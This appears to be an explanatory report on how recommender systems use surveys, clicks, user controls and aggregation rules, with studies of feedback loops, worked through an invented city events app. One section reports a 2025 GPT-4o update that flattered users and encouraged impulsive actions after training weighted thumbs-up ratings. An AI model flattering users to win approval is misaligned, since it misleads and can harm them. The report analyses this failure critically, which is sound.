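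As a check, an operator can ask users a broader question and keep the answers out of the ranking formula. YouTube has asked users about their homepage as a whole, and listed "too few videos from new topics/channels" as a possible complaint. But changes in ranking barely affect broad measures. A major change at Facebook in 2018 increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent, and most changes have effects too small to detect. An operator needs about 37,500 answers in each of two groups to distinguish 60 per cent satisfied from 61 per cent with the usual statistical safeguards, and the culture office has 300. It would do better to ask whether residents had recently seen an event in their own district that interested them, since the workshop's participants found it much easier to change the answers to narrow questions than to broad ones.

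### Asking viewers or asking journalists

Public broadcasters have a further reason to look beyond clicks, because they have duties to the public as a whole. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, describe how two of them put public value into their recommenders. The Dutch broadcaster NPO uses a mobile app to ask thousands of audience members every day about programmes they have watched. It turns the answers into a measure of public value and uses that as a weight in its recommender. At Swedish Radio, journalists instead label their own stories according to whether they serve key public service goals.

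A journalist's label is available as soon as the story is published, which helps with news that will be out of date by evening. But journalists are judging their own work, which may bias their labels. NPO's viewers have no such stake, but they can only rate a programme after watching it. If a dull title puts off nine in ten viewers, the rating reflects only the opinions of those who watched.

Professionals don't necessarily agree with each other either. For *Diversity of What?* (2024), Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues interviewed twelve people at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library about what makes a set of recommendations diverse. The interviewees' ideas varied so much that Vrijenhoek and colleagues doubt a standard definition is possible. They also cite earlier interviews at nine European public media organisations, whose staff considered diversity essential but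 were reluctant to let an algorithm replace editorial control.

In *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) argue for keeping editors involved. They want recommenders for music, films and books to acquaint the whole population with neglected kinds of work, such as non-Western music, so that people share some of their cultural experience. They propose a measure of how far a system does this, using categories chosen by editors who answer to a wider community. Individual ratings suit this task poorly, because listeners can hardly ask for music they have never come across. But the argument depends on the editors being answerable, and the public has no way to object to a label that journalists apply in the newsroom.

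Meese and Herbertson propose letting a representative sample of the public make the judgement. Their method, civic ground truth, starts with every article that News.com.au, a popular Australian site, publishes in a month. Software labels each headline with the emotional charge of its wording, how unusual its combination of words is, and the prominence of the people and places it mentions, measured by their Wikipedia page views. A clustering algorithm groups similar articles, and the researchers draw a sample from every group.

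A nationally representative panel then rates the sampled articles. Panellists read a short description of the public interest, then judge how far each article serves it and how much the article interests them personally. A model learns which features go with which ratings and predicts scores for articles nobody has rated. A recommender could use these scores as a weight when it reorders its list.

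Meese and Herbertson had not yet run the survey when they published the proposal, so there are no results by which to judge the method. Its success depends largely on whether headline features carry any information about public value. A finance minister and a pop star may have equally busy Wikipedia pages, and a report on water pipes can be important without containing any surprising words. Meese and Herbertson acknowledge that their measure of prominence tends to favour celebrities and popular culture.

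The researchers are not worried about socially desirable answers, which might help, since the aim is to have people judge as citizens. That is reasonable as long as nobody treats the scores as a forecast of what people will read. But the researchers also influence the answers by describing the public interest before asking about it, and they concede that the labelling isn't wholly bottom-up.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

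Surveys, ratings and user controls are useful only if what people say they want differs from what they click on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of the ranking on Twitter (now X) in February 2023.

Researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

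The comparison with the most recent tweets separates the algorithm's effect from the user's own choice of accounts. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) also found that the algorithm amplified emotional and toxic tweets. But as Milli and colleagues point out, users might prefer the more emotional posts from the accounts they follow. Asking users about each tweet was a way to test this.

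Milli and colleagues report differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much answers typically vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Compared with the most recent tweets, those the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47), were more partisan (0.24) and showed more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading the algorithm's choices, people felt worse about their political opponents (0.17).

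Users' stated preferences were less clear-cut. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection across all tweets, by 0.06, but disfavored its selection of political tweets, by 0.18. The audit therefore gives little support to the idea that people dislike whatever engages them, although engagement and stated preference did conflict for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranking by stated preference. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged, they took the ten the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed at about the same level.

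This side effect suggests that participants were not just trying to appear fair-minded. If they had been, they probably would not have kept the insults to their opponents and dropped the replies. This helps answer a common objection to surveys, which is that people tell researchers what sounds good. Economists often trust behaviour more than words partly for this reason.

When Milli and colleagues broke ties by placing the less hostile tweet first, the list contained far less hostility and no longer increased exposure to the reader's own side. This rule adds a value judgement that the users had not made.

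Nobody used the simulated timeline, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of the tweets in its small pool. A real platform could search millions of posts for courteous posts by opponents. The participants were also younger, and more often Democrats, than Twitter users in a national election survey. The audit is good evidence that a gap existed on Twitter in early 2023, but weaker evidence about what ranking by stated preference would do over several months.

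*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what 715 American users said mattered to them in life, such as caring for others or tradition, with the values a language model identified in their feeds in September and October 2024. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm amplified from among those posts. The misalignment was stronger for Democrats, and in a repeat study it disappeared for Republicans.

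Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. The posts people liked tended to match their values, with correlations of 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans. For replies, the correlations were −0.07 and 0.06, presumably because people often reply to object. X's 2023 ranking weights were far higher for replies than for likes, so an algorithm using them could respond to an objection by showing the person more similar posts. This explanation is plausible but unproven. It draws on 961 engagement events from 149 people, only a few of the events were replies, and Epstein and colleagues say it needs a causal test.

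If they are right, an operator could narrow the gap without a survey by giving less weight to the responses that arguments produce. In 2021 Facebook removed the boost it had given political posts for predicted comments and shares, according to a press report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### Buttons, topic settings and requests in words

User controls, such as "show less" buttons, account blocking and lists of preferred topics, let people change their recommendations without waiting to be asked for feedback. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop reported that fewer than 10% of their users use any control other than "follow". One platform increased participation up to tenfold through changes such as making controls easier to find.

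Low use of a setting doesn't mean that people are happy with the default. An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a court case, compared two ways of offering a setting that hides the number of likes. When users had to switch it on, 0.72 per cent did so. When Meta switched it on for them and they could switch it off, 35 per cent left it on. Neither figure measures how many users wanted likes hidden.

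A rarely used control can improve the ranking even for people who never use it. Facebook found in 2022 that users gave negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. It trained a model on signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions of dislikes in the ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 per cent, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. Used like this, a control works much like a survey, except that users choose whether to take part. Some people use controls to push other people's posts down, and platforms try to limit the effect by capping the signals or scoring how much they trust each user.

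It is harder to establish what a button does for the person who presses it. On Facebook, pressing "Show More" or "Show Less" under a reel temporarily raises or lowers the score of that reel and similar ones, according to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023). Two years later, the company added a "Not Interested" button, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). Neither control records why someone used it. If a resident pressed "show less" in the events app because a rock concert cost 60 euros, the app might hide a free rock concert in the park.

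Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out that feeling in control differs from being in control, and they list controls that people will actually use among the field's open problems. Milli and colleagues cite research in which users struggled to align recommendations with their stated preferences even when they had controls. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a control works. A better test is to compare the recommendations before someone uses it, just after, and a month later.

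Even developers who want their controls to work can find it difficult to check whether they do. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that has sent subscribers a personalised newsletter of Associated Press articles since January 2025. Subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale and can change the ratings at any time.

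The platform's model compares new headlines with headlines that a reader has clicked on, so it can't directly use a declared interest in a topic such as sport. The team therefore gives it a written definition of each topic in place of a headline. The system estimates interest and disinterest separately, then subtracts the disinterest score from the interest score. It then merges the topic-based ranking with the one based on clicks.

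This seems to work acceptably for people with narrow interests. But Higley and colleagues found no straightforward way to balance declared interests against clicks, as when someone declares no interest in sport but clicks on every football story. They knew of no public news dataset that included declared preferences, and few standard accuracy measures test whether a system respects them. The team still relies largely on reading the newsletters and judging whether they look right, which it doesn't find entirely satisfactory. It also worries that readers with full control might filter out news they ought to know about.

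Users could avoid the limits of fixed topic lists by describing the feed they want in ordinary words. Some participants in the 2024 workshop thought an AI assistant could turn these descriptions into ranking changes. They reasoned that what people want is too varied for any set of buttons. Others doubted that users who won't press a button would write a sentence, and noted that the assistant would need enough information about the items.

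Both difficulties appear in the events app. A resident types, "Fewer arena shows, and nothing I can't get home from by tram." An assistant can probably understand the request, but many events have no end time listed, so it must either guess when they finish or hide them. The resident also hasn't said how many fewer arena shows they want, so someone at the culture office has to choose a number.

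## What happens when a system is retrained on responses to its own recommendations?

Although the culture office also learns from surveys and buttons, most of its training data are clicks on events that its own app recommended. When the office retrains the system on those clicks, an event with an early lead in clicks can widen that lead even if residents like other events just as much. In simulations, repeated retraining often concentrates demand on popular items and makes users' choices more alike, though the effect is much weaker in music data than in retail data. Engineers can partly correct for this, provided that users' tastes stay the same and every item is shown occasionally.

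### Why the logs are biased

A resident can't click on a puppet show that the app never showed her, so her log looks the same whether she would have loved it or hated it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls this exposure bias and distinguishes it from position bias, which is the extra attention that items near the top of a list receive regardless of merit.

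The invented events app shows how these biases build up. A brass band concert and a photography exhibition appeal equally to residents, and one in ten people who see either listing clicks on it. By chance, the app has shown the concert 550 times and the exhibition 450 times, so the logs hold 55 and 45 clicks. Suppose the app ranks events by total clicks and gives the top event 800 of every 1,000 views. The office retrains the app after each round of 1,000 views.

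| | Concert clicks | Exhibition clicks | Concert's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| After round 1 | 135 | 65 | 68% |
| After round 2 | 215 | 85 | 72% |
| After round 3 | 295 | 105 | 74% |

With more rounds, the concert's share would approach 80 per cent, which is the share of views that the ranking gives to the leader. With only 200 views a round, the exhibition would need clicks from more than 40 per cent of the people who saw it to start closing the gap, so it would have to be over four times as appealing as the concert.

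Dividing clicks by views corrects for the concert's greater exposure. The concert has 295 clicks from 2,950 views and the exhibition has 105 from 1,050, which is 10 per cent for both. But this works only if a "view" means that somebody looked. If residents always look at the first place on the list and look at the tenth only half the time, an equally appealing event in tenth place will get clicks from 5 per cent of its appearances. The engineer then has to estimate how often people look at each position. This method also can't estimate the appeal of an event with no views.

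Real recommenders use more elaborate models than a running total, but De Pasquale and colleagues warn that models trained on logs can still systematically underestimate the value of items from creators who have had little exposure.

### Do users become more alike?

Later researchers often cite *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) for the claim that feedback loops homogenise users, making their choices more alike. The evidence is a simulation of 100 users. At every step, ten new items appeared and each user picked one item, based on its place on the list and a fairly accurate idea of how much they would enjoy it. Users' tastes never changed, and no user picked the same item twice.

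Chaney and colleagues compared several recommendation methods under two training schedules. In one, they trained each method once, after 50 steps, and observed the users for another 50. In the other, they retrained each method at every step from 11 to 100.

Chaney and colleagues measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of items that two users have both chosen divided by the number that at least one of them has chosen. If two residents have each been to ten events and four of those were the same, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes ought to overlap to some extent, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the same users would have had under an ideal system that knew their true tastes.

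When the system was trained only once, users' choices became slightly more similar than the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, every method except random recommendation made choices more similar than the ideal, and the excess kept growing without making users any better off. Recommending the most popular items increased similarity the most across the whole population. Users whose choices had moved closest to those of their nearest neighbour also tended to get the least enjoyment, so people with unusual tastes may be harmed most.

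*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the simulation from the published description, without the original code, and ran 400 trials per method instead of ten. The curves differ in detail from the originals, but homogenisation was again much greater with repeated training than with a single training. A programming error or chance therefore probably didn't cause the original result. Since the replication uses the same assumptions about how people choose, it can't confirm that real people choose that way.

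### Variety for each person, concentration overall

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses purchase data from 2,191 Amazon customers, covering 1,561 product categories. After six months of real purchases, the simulation runs for 24 months, and the recommender is retrained every month. For each purchase, a simulated customer takes one of 20 recommended items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise the customer chooses from a mixture of popular items, past purchases and unfamiliar items drawn at random.

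The researchers measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of them. They calculated it for each customer's purchases and for all customers' purchases combined. The table compares what changed under two of the methods they tested when customers always followed recommendations instead of never following them.

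| Change at full adoption | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of each customer's purchases | Down 11% | Down 35% |
| Variety of all purchases together | Down 28% | About the same |
| Similarity between customers | Up 110% | Down 33% |

LightGCN ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items. NeuMF was the most accurate method in the test, so in this simulation, at least, accuracy did not require concentrating recommendations on so few items. Neither method helped the customers who bought least very much.

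Each person's purchases can become more varied while demand as a whole concentrates. Suppose ten residents each go out four times a month, three times to a venue in their own neighbourhood and once to the arena. The arena gets 10 of the 40 visits. The app's recommendations then lead each resident to swap one local evening for another arena show. Everyone now divides their evenings equally between two places, so each person's Gini coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0. The arena's share of visits doubles from a quarter to half, and each local venue loses a third of its visits.

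The example also shows a weakness in the measure. The individual coefficient only measures how evenly people spread their visits among the places they already go, so everyone counts as having more varied habits even though nobody has discovered a new venue. By this standard, a resident who alternates between two venues has more varied habits than one who goes to a favourite jazz club six times and to four other places once each.

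Four months later, the same team qualified that finding in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They added the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users, covering 9,254 artists, and simulated eight recommendation methods on both music and retail data. When they compared adoption rates in the final month, heavier use of recommendations again mostly went with more even individual consumption, especially in music. But when they held the adoption rate fixed and followed people over time, each person's consumption became less even under every method in both datasets. Heavy users' consumption started out more even, then narrowed much as everyone else's did.

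Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the feedback loop, but their results suggest that the loop can't be the whole explanation. They report the same trend at all adoption rates, and the rates they tested include zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. The simulated customers also draw 40 per cent of their own options from their past purchases. Someone who has bought five items once each starts with a coefficient of zero, which can only rise as purchases repeat. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from how the simulation models choice and counts purchases.

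The effects on overall demand were much larger in the retail data than in the music data. In the retail data, one method, SpectralCF, raised the collective coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, and three methods more than doubled the similarity between customers. In the music data, overall concentration changed little and similarity rose by at most 15 per cent. The most popular music gained almost no new listeners, though existing fans played it more. ItemKNN, an older method that recommends items similar to a user's past choices, brought new listeners to niche music.

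Barlacchi and colleagues link the difference to listeners being spread thinly across a much larger catalogue. The music results are probably the better guide for a cultural app, but the match isn't close, because fans can replay a song but can't attend a past concert.

These simulations show what follows from a set of rules that leave a lot out. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 simulations ignore price sensitivity, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty, and that they didn't vary how often the system retrains. They also copied the number of purchases on each day from real records, so a simulated customer who gets poor recommendations can't buy less or leave.

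Barlacchi and colleagues cite evidence from real platforms. In an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on an online retail site, recommendations made each person's purchases more varied but purchases overall less varied. In research on Spotify, recommendations reduced the variety of what people listened to. Concentration in retail therefore has some support outside simulations, but the effect on individual variety remains disputed.

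### Do cultural suppliers lose exposure?

In an early attempt to measure whether recommender systems show people local culture, Lesota and colleagues (2022) compared the share of local tracks in music recommendations with the share in what Last.fm users already listened to. NeuMF recommended less local music than people listened to, and ItemKNN recommended more in most countries.

In *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024), Matrosova, Louail and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from 30,000 users of the streaming service Deezer, 10,000 each from France, Germany and Brazil. With the original settings and ten recommended tracks, both methods now favoured local music in all three countries. Whether a method favoured local music could also change when the researchers trained a model on one country's data instead of all the data, or recommended more tracks.

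The results also depended on how "local" was defined. On the Deezer data, NeuMF was biased against German music when artists were assigned to the country where they worked, and towards it when they were assigned to the country they came from. Among French users' streams that had a country label, the local share ranged from 34 to 50 per cent depending on the source of the labels. Between 24 and 64 per cent of streams had no label, depending on the country and the source.

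These results make it hard to argue that recommenders generally disadvantage local music or generally favor it. Matrosova and colleagues measured a single round of recommendations without retraining, so their work doesn't show how the feedback loop affects recommendations over time. A national average can also hide what happens to individual suppliers. For example, the local share would rise if every French listener received more tracks by the same three French rappers, even though other French musicians would be no better off.

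More recent work gives reasons to expect concentration but does not measure it for cultural suppliers. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that concentration would persist even if a model predicted everyone's enjoyment perfectly, because a ranking turns small differences in score into large differences in attention. They describe how newcomers struggle to get noticed and creators move towards formats known to attract engagement.

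In the events app, the gallery running the photography exhibition sees that few residents click on its listing. Unless the office shares how many residents saw the listing, the gallery can't tell whether people dislike its exhibitions or don't know about them. If the gallery stops listing them, the logs will contain no further clicks on photography, and the office could easily mistake that for a lack of demand.

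### When tastes change too

All the simulations so far measure people's choices without allowing recommendations to alter their underlying tastes. De Pasquale and colleagues drop that assumption. They describe the user and the recommender as two linked systems, in which the user's next state depends on their current state and on what the system recommends:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, yₜ)

Here x is the user's state (including their tastes), y is the recommended content, and t is the time step. The function f describes how one affects the other.

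Suppose two residents start with identical tastes, each clicking on 10 per cent of both jazz and chamber music listings. The app happens to show jazz to one and chamber music to the other. Every concert they attend raises their click rate for that genre by two percentage points. After five concerts, each clicks on 20 per cent of listings in the genre she was shown and still 10 per cent in the other. If the office now corrects for exposure by dividing clicks by views, it gets accurate figures for both residents and has reason to show each of them more of the same. The correction can't remove the difference between them because their tastes now differ, even though the difference began with what the app happened to show them first.

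It is then unclear which preferences the app should serve. The office could use the tastes residents had before they used the app, but that would treat every taste acquired since as an error, and a culture office presumably wants people to develop new tastes. Serving current tastes respects people as they are, but it also lets an operator improve its satisfaction figures by making people easier to please.

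The office could ask residents whether they are glad of the change. This fits the idea that a recommender should do what users want on reflection, but the person reflecting has already changed. The new jazz fan will probably approve of jazz, and she would probably have approved of chamber music had the accident gone the other way. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that solving this problem requires knowing people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, the office could ask a resident in advance whether she wants the app to introduce her to genres she doesn't know. It would then have her permission to influence her tastes without having to decide which of her possible later tastes is the true one, although she still couldn't fully foresee what she was agreeing to.

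### User ratings and flattery in a chatbot

Training on explicit ratings can also push a system in the wrong direction. In one documented case, which involved a chatbot rather than a recommender, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

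OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong with its April update to ChatGPT. In the training it describes, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The relative weights of the signals shape the model's behaviour, much as the weights in a ranking objective shape a list. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes related to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

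OpenAI's tests before the release failed to stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users. Its live tests typically include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. If it tested this update the same way, it relied partly on the same signal that had helped cause the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

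OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Training can also directly make a chatbot's answers more flattering because the chatbot composes them, whereas a recommender can only choose from what suppliers offer. The case shows that adding honest ratings from real users can make a system worse while the usual measures improve, but it involves only one update, so it doesn't show effects building up over many rounds of retraining.

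OpenAI has since promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when live tests look good. A comparable rule for the events app could delay a launch if an experienced librarian is uneasy about the new lists, even if the share of yes answers has gone up.

### Random exploration

One way to break the loop is to recommend at random. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) points out that random recommendations don't depend on past responses, but that using them alone would make a system unacceptably bad. An operator can limit the damage by making only part of the list random.

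Suppose the events app gives one of its ten places to an event drawn at random from all 900. If residents click on 4 per cent of random events and 10 per cent of chosen ones, the average list gets 0.94 clicks instead of 1.00, a 6 per cent loss that seems acceptable. But the office needs about 370 views of an event to estimate its click rate to within two percentage points, or 333,000 lists to cover all 900 events. At 20,000 app opens a week, this would take nearly seventeen weeks, and the events are over within a month.

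The office could instead estimate click rates for thirty types of event, which would take about four days. It would then learn whether residents like readings, but not whether they would like this particular one. Exploration is much better suited to songs and films, which stay in the catalogue for years. The random draw must also come before the candidate filter.

### Correcting for exposure

Inverse-probability weighting divides each recorded response by the probability that the system would show the item. In one round of the earlier example, the concert has 80 clicks and a probability of 0.8, and the exhibition has 20 clicks and a probability of 0.2, so both have a weighted count of 100. Chaney and colleagues briefly tried weighting in their simulation and found that, with repeated training, it could make users both better off and less alike.

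The method is unreliable for items that rarely appear. If an item has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in a list, a click on it counts as 1,000 clicks, and no click counts as zero. The average over many rounds would be right, but the estimate from any one round could be far off. Engineers can cap the weights to make the estimates steadier, but this lets some of the bias back in.

The method fails altogether when a possible recommendation has a probability of zero. Krauth and colleagues explain that it requires positivity, meaning that every possible recommendation must have some chance of occurring. Many recommenders violate this condition by never showing a user the same item twice. The events app also violates it, because it always shows the ten highest-scoring events and never any others.

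### Causal adjustment

Krauth and colleagues propose a method for handling some of these gaps. It estimates how a user would respond to an item if the operator recommended it regardless of the model's estimates of the user's tastes. They argue that past responses influence later recommendations only through those estimates. If engineers know the estimates at each step and the resulting probability of recommending each item, they can correct for the loop. When an item had no chance of being recommended at one time, the method uses responses from times when it did.

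This correction is fairly easy to add to an existing system because it only changes how much each response counts in training. In simulations, it improved predictions more than earlier corrections did, and it could reduce homogenisation caused by the feedback loop. Those results don't show that it would work on a live platform, where its assumptions are harder to meet.

The method assumes that showing one item doesn't affect responses to others at the same time, but two concerts at eight o'clock on a Friday compete for the same residents. It also assumes that responses don't change over time. That rules out the two residents whose tastes diverged, as well as a carol concert, which appeals to far fewer people in January. Krauth and colleagues describe an extension for changing tastes, but the engineer has to specify a model of how tastes vary with time. Finally, every pairing of a user and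 an item must have had some chance of occurring. If the filter has always kept experimental theatre from a resident, no adjustment can reveal what she thinks of it.

### Held-out users

An engineer might check whether any of these corrections work by testing a new model on old logs. Chaney and colleagues warn that such tests favour models similar to the one that produced the logs. In the events app, a new model that ranks events much like the current one will predict last month's clicks well, because residents could only click on events the current model showed them.

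A held-out group offers a fairer comparison. The office could randomly choose 2,000 of the app's 40,000 users and keep them out of the feedback loop for several months, but it would have to decide what to show them instead. Using a list sorted by date would measure the effect of personalisation as a whole, not just retraining. A model that the office stopped retraining in March would have little data on June's events, so the comparison would partly measure how out of date the model was.

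The office could train a separate model on the held-out group's responses to partly random lists. That model would probably be worse whatever the effect of the feedback loop, because it would learn from only 2,000 people. To separate the effect of the loop from the effect of having less data, the office would need another group of 2,000 with its own model, retrained in the usual way on that group's responses.

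The people in a held-out group may get worse recommendations for months, and a small city may learn little from the test. Even if everyone answered a survey, comparing 2,000 held-out users with the other 38,000 would reliably detect only differences of about three percentage points or more in the share who are satisfied. The test also can't reveal harm to both groups. If the photography gallery closes because the app stopped showing its exhibitions to most residents, the held-out users lose it too.

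## Whose preferences prevail when users disagree?

Even if the culture office removed every bias from its logs, it would still have to choose between residents who want different things. An aggregation rule turns many people's judgements into one decision, and different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. No rule avoids every drawback, so choosing one requires a judgement about what is fair. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, publishes only notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. The published notes seem to inform both Democrats and Republicans, but most submitted notes never appear.

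### Three rules, three winners

Personalised lists avoid many conflicts, since the app can show jazz to one resident and opera to another. But some decisions apply to everyone. Suppose the invented events app features one event at the top of every resident's screen, and the office asks 100 residents which of three candidate events they approve of. Sixty belong to group X, who mostly like popular shows, and forty to group Y, who mostly like experimental ones.

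| | Item P | Item Q | Item R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in group X (60 people) | 90% | 55% | 20% |
| Approval in group Y (40 people) | 10% | 55% | 95% |
| Total approvals | **58** | 55 | 50 |
| Average of the two group rates | 0.50 | 0.55 | **0.575** |
| Lower of the two group rates | 0.10 | **0.55** | 0.20 |

P wins if we count total approvals. This is fair if fairness means giving every person the same weight. But if tastes and group sizes stay the same, group X gets its favourite every week and group Y never does. The result also depends on who uses the app. If X had 55 residents and Y had 45, with the same approval rates, Q would narrowly win.

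Averaging the two group rates selects R. This gives the groups equal weight, so each member of Y counts one and a half times as much as each member of X. That may be reasonable if the groups are language communities with a claim to equal recognition, but it is harder to defend if one group is a dozen people with a shared hobby.

If the office compares each option's lower rate and picks the option where that rate is highest, it chooses Q. This rule assumes that pleasing one group even more can't make up for neglecting another. It protects minorities, but it can also give a tiny group something close to a veto. If the office treated five residents who all dislike Q as a third group, Q's lowest rate would drop to zero.

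The result also depends on how the office draws the groups. Suppose 60 of the same 100 residents live in the inner districts and 40 in the outer ones. Q is expensive and hard to reach, so its 55 approvals come from 50 inner residents and only 5 outer ones. P has 36 inner and 22 outer approvals, and R has 30 and 20. The lower of the two groups' approval rates is 55 per cent for P, 12.5 per cent for Q and 50 per cent for R, so the rule that chose Q now chooses P, even though no resident has changed their mind.

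### Taking turns

The office could also feature P one week and R the next. Over time, members of X would approve of 55 per cent of featured events and members of Y would approve of 52.5 per cent, almost the same as if the office featured Q every week. Unlike Q, which is a compromise, alternating would give each group an event it loves every other week.

*Fairness and Diversity in the Recommendation and Ranking of Participatory Media Content* (Muskaan, Dhaliwal and Seth, 2019) presents a recommender designed for Mobile Vaani, a voice platform in rural India. People call from ordinary phones to listen to a list of recorded messages, and can leave their own. The platform's managers decide whether each side of a topic gets a minimum amount of exposure or all sides get equal exposure. The algorithm tracks how much exposure each message still needs and moves those furthest behind up the list. It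 also limits how many messages in each list may come from one side, to keep the list varied, while the exposure policy applies to all callers together over a longer period.

The two policies can produce very different lists. If three sides of a debate would otherwise get 70, 20 and 10 per cent of listening, a minimum of 15 per cent helps only the smallest, whereas equal exposure more than triples the smallest share and roughly halves the largest. Muskaan and colleagues leave this choice to the managers. Their method also needs rough estimates of how many people will call and how far down the list they will listen. These are fairly predictable for Mobile Vaani because the enterprise's budget caps usage, but the managers of a new app would have to guess.

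### What the impossibility theorems rule out

It is natural to ask whether a cleverer rule would satisfy everyone's idea of fairness. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, for rankings, some reasonable demands can't all be met at once. His theorem applies when two or more people rank at least three options, they may rank them in any order, and the rule must always produce a consistent group ranking. It asks for three further things:

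- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

No rule meets all of these conditions. The Borda rule, which the food donation project used to combine its stakeholders' models, breaks the condition about pairs. Suppose three residents rank a film above a folk concert above a poetry slam, and two rank the concert first, the slam second and the film last. With two points for first place and one for second, the concert wins with 7 points to the film's 6 and the slam's 2. If the slam drops out, the film beats the concert by three votes to two, even though no resident's preference between them has changed.

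There are several ways to avoid the problem Arrow's theorem describes. With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions. It also works with more options if the number of residents is odd, they agree on how to place the events along a line, such as from quiet to loud, and each resident likes an event less the further it is from their favourite. The theorem doesn't apply to ratings and approvals because they contain more information than a ranking. Total approvals can rank P, Q and R consistently, and removing R doesn't affect the order of P and Q as long as residents judge each event on its own. However, adding up approvals assumes that one person's "yes" is worth as much as another's.

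In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related theorem about rules that use people's rankings to pick a single winner without chance. If at least three options can win, people may hold any ranking, and nobody is a dictator, then in some situation a person does better by misreporting their preferences. In the Borda example, if one of the film's supporters dishonestly puts the folk concert last, the two events tie at 6 points. If a second supporter does the same, the film wins.

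Switching to ratings doesn't remove this problem, since Gibbard proved a more general version of the theorem that covers them too. But people have no reason to vote dishonestly when there are only two options, or when preferences lie along a line and the median favourite wins. Drawing one resident's ballot at random also gives everyone a reason to be honest, though few operators would want to explain that method to users. The theorem doesn't show how often lying would help or whether people would know enough about others' votes to try it.

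### How Community Notes combines ratings

Community Notes lets users of X write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate whether those notes are helpful. It annotates posts rather than recommending them, but it is a useful case because X publishes the ratings and the code. Other platforms, including Meta and TikTok, have adopted the idea. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a system that looks for agreement among contributors who normally disagree, as judged only by their past ratings. Neither Meta nor TikTok gives outsiders access to its data or algorithm.

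Twitter launched the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. An early version selected notes that at least 84 per cent of raters found helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced it:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + rater position × note position

The overall mean is a baseline for all ratings. Leniency is how readily a rater calls notes helpful. Each rater and each note also has a position on a line with zero in the middle. The predicted rating rises when a rater and a note are on the same side, because the product of their positions is positive, and falls when they are on opposite sides. Helpfulness is the appeal a note has left after the model accounts for these other terms.

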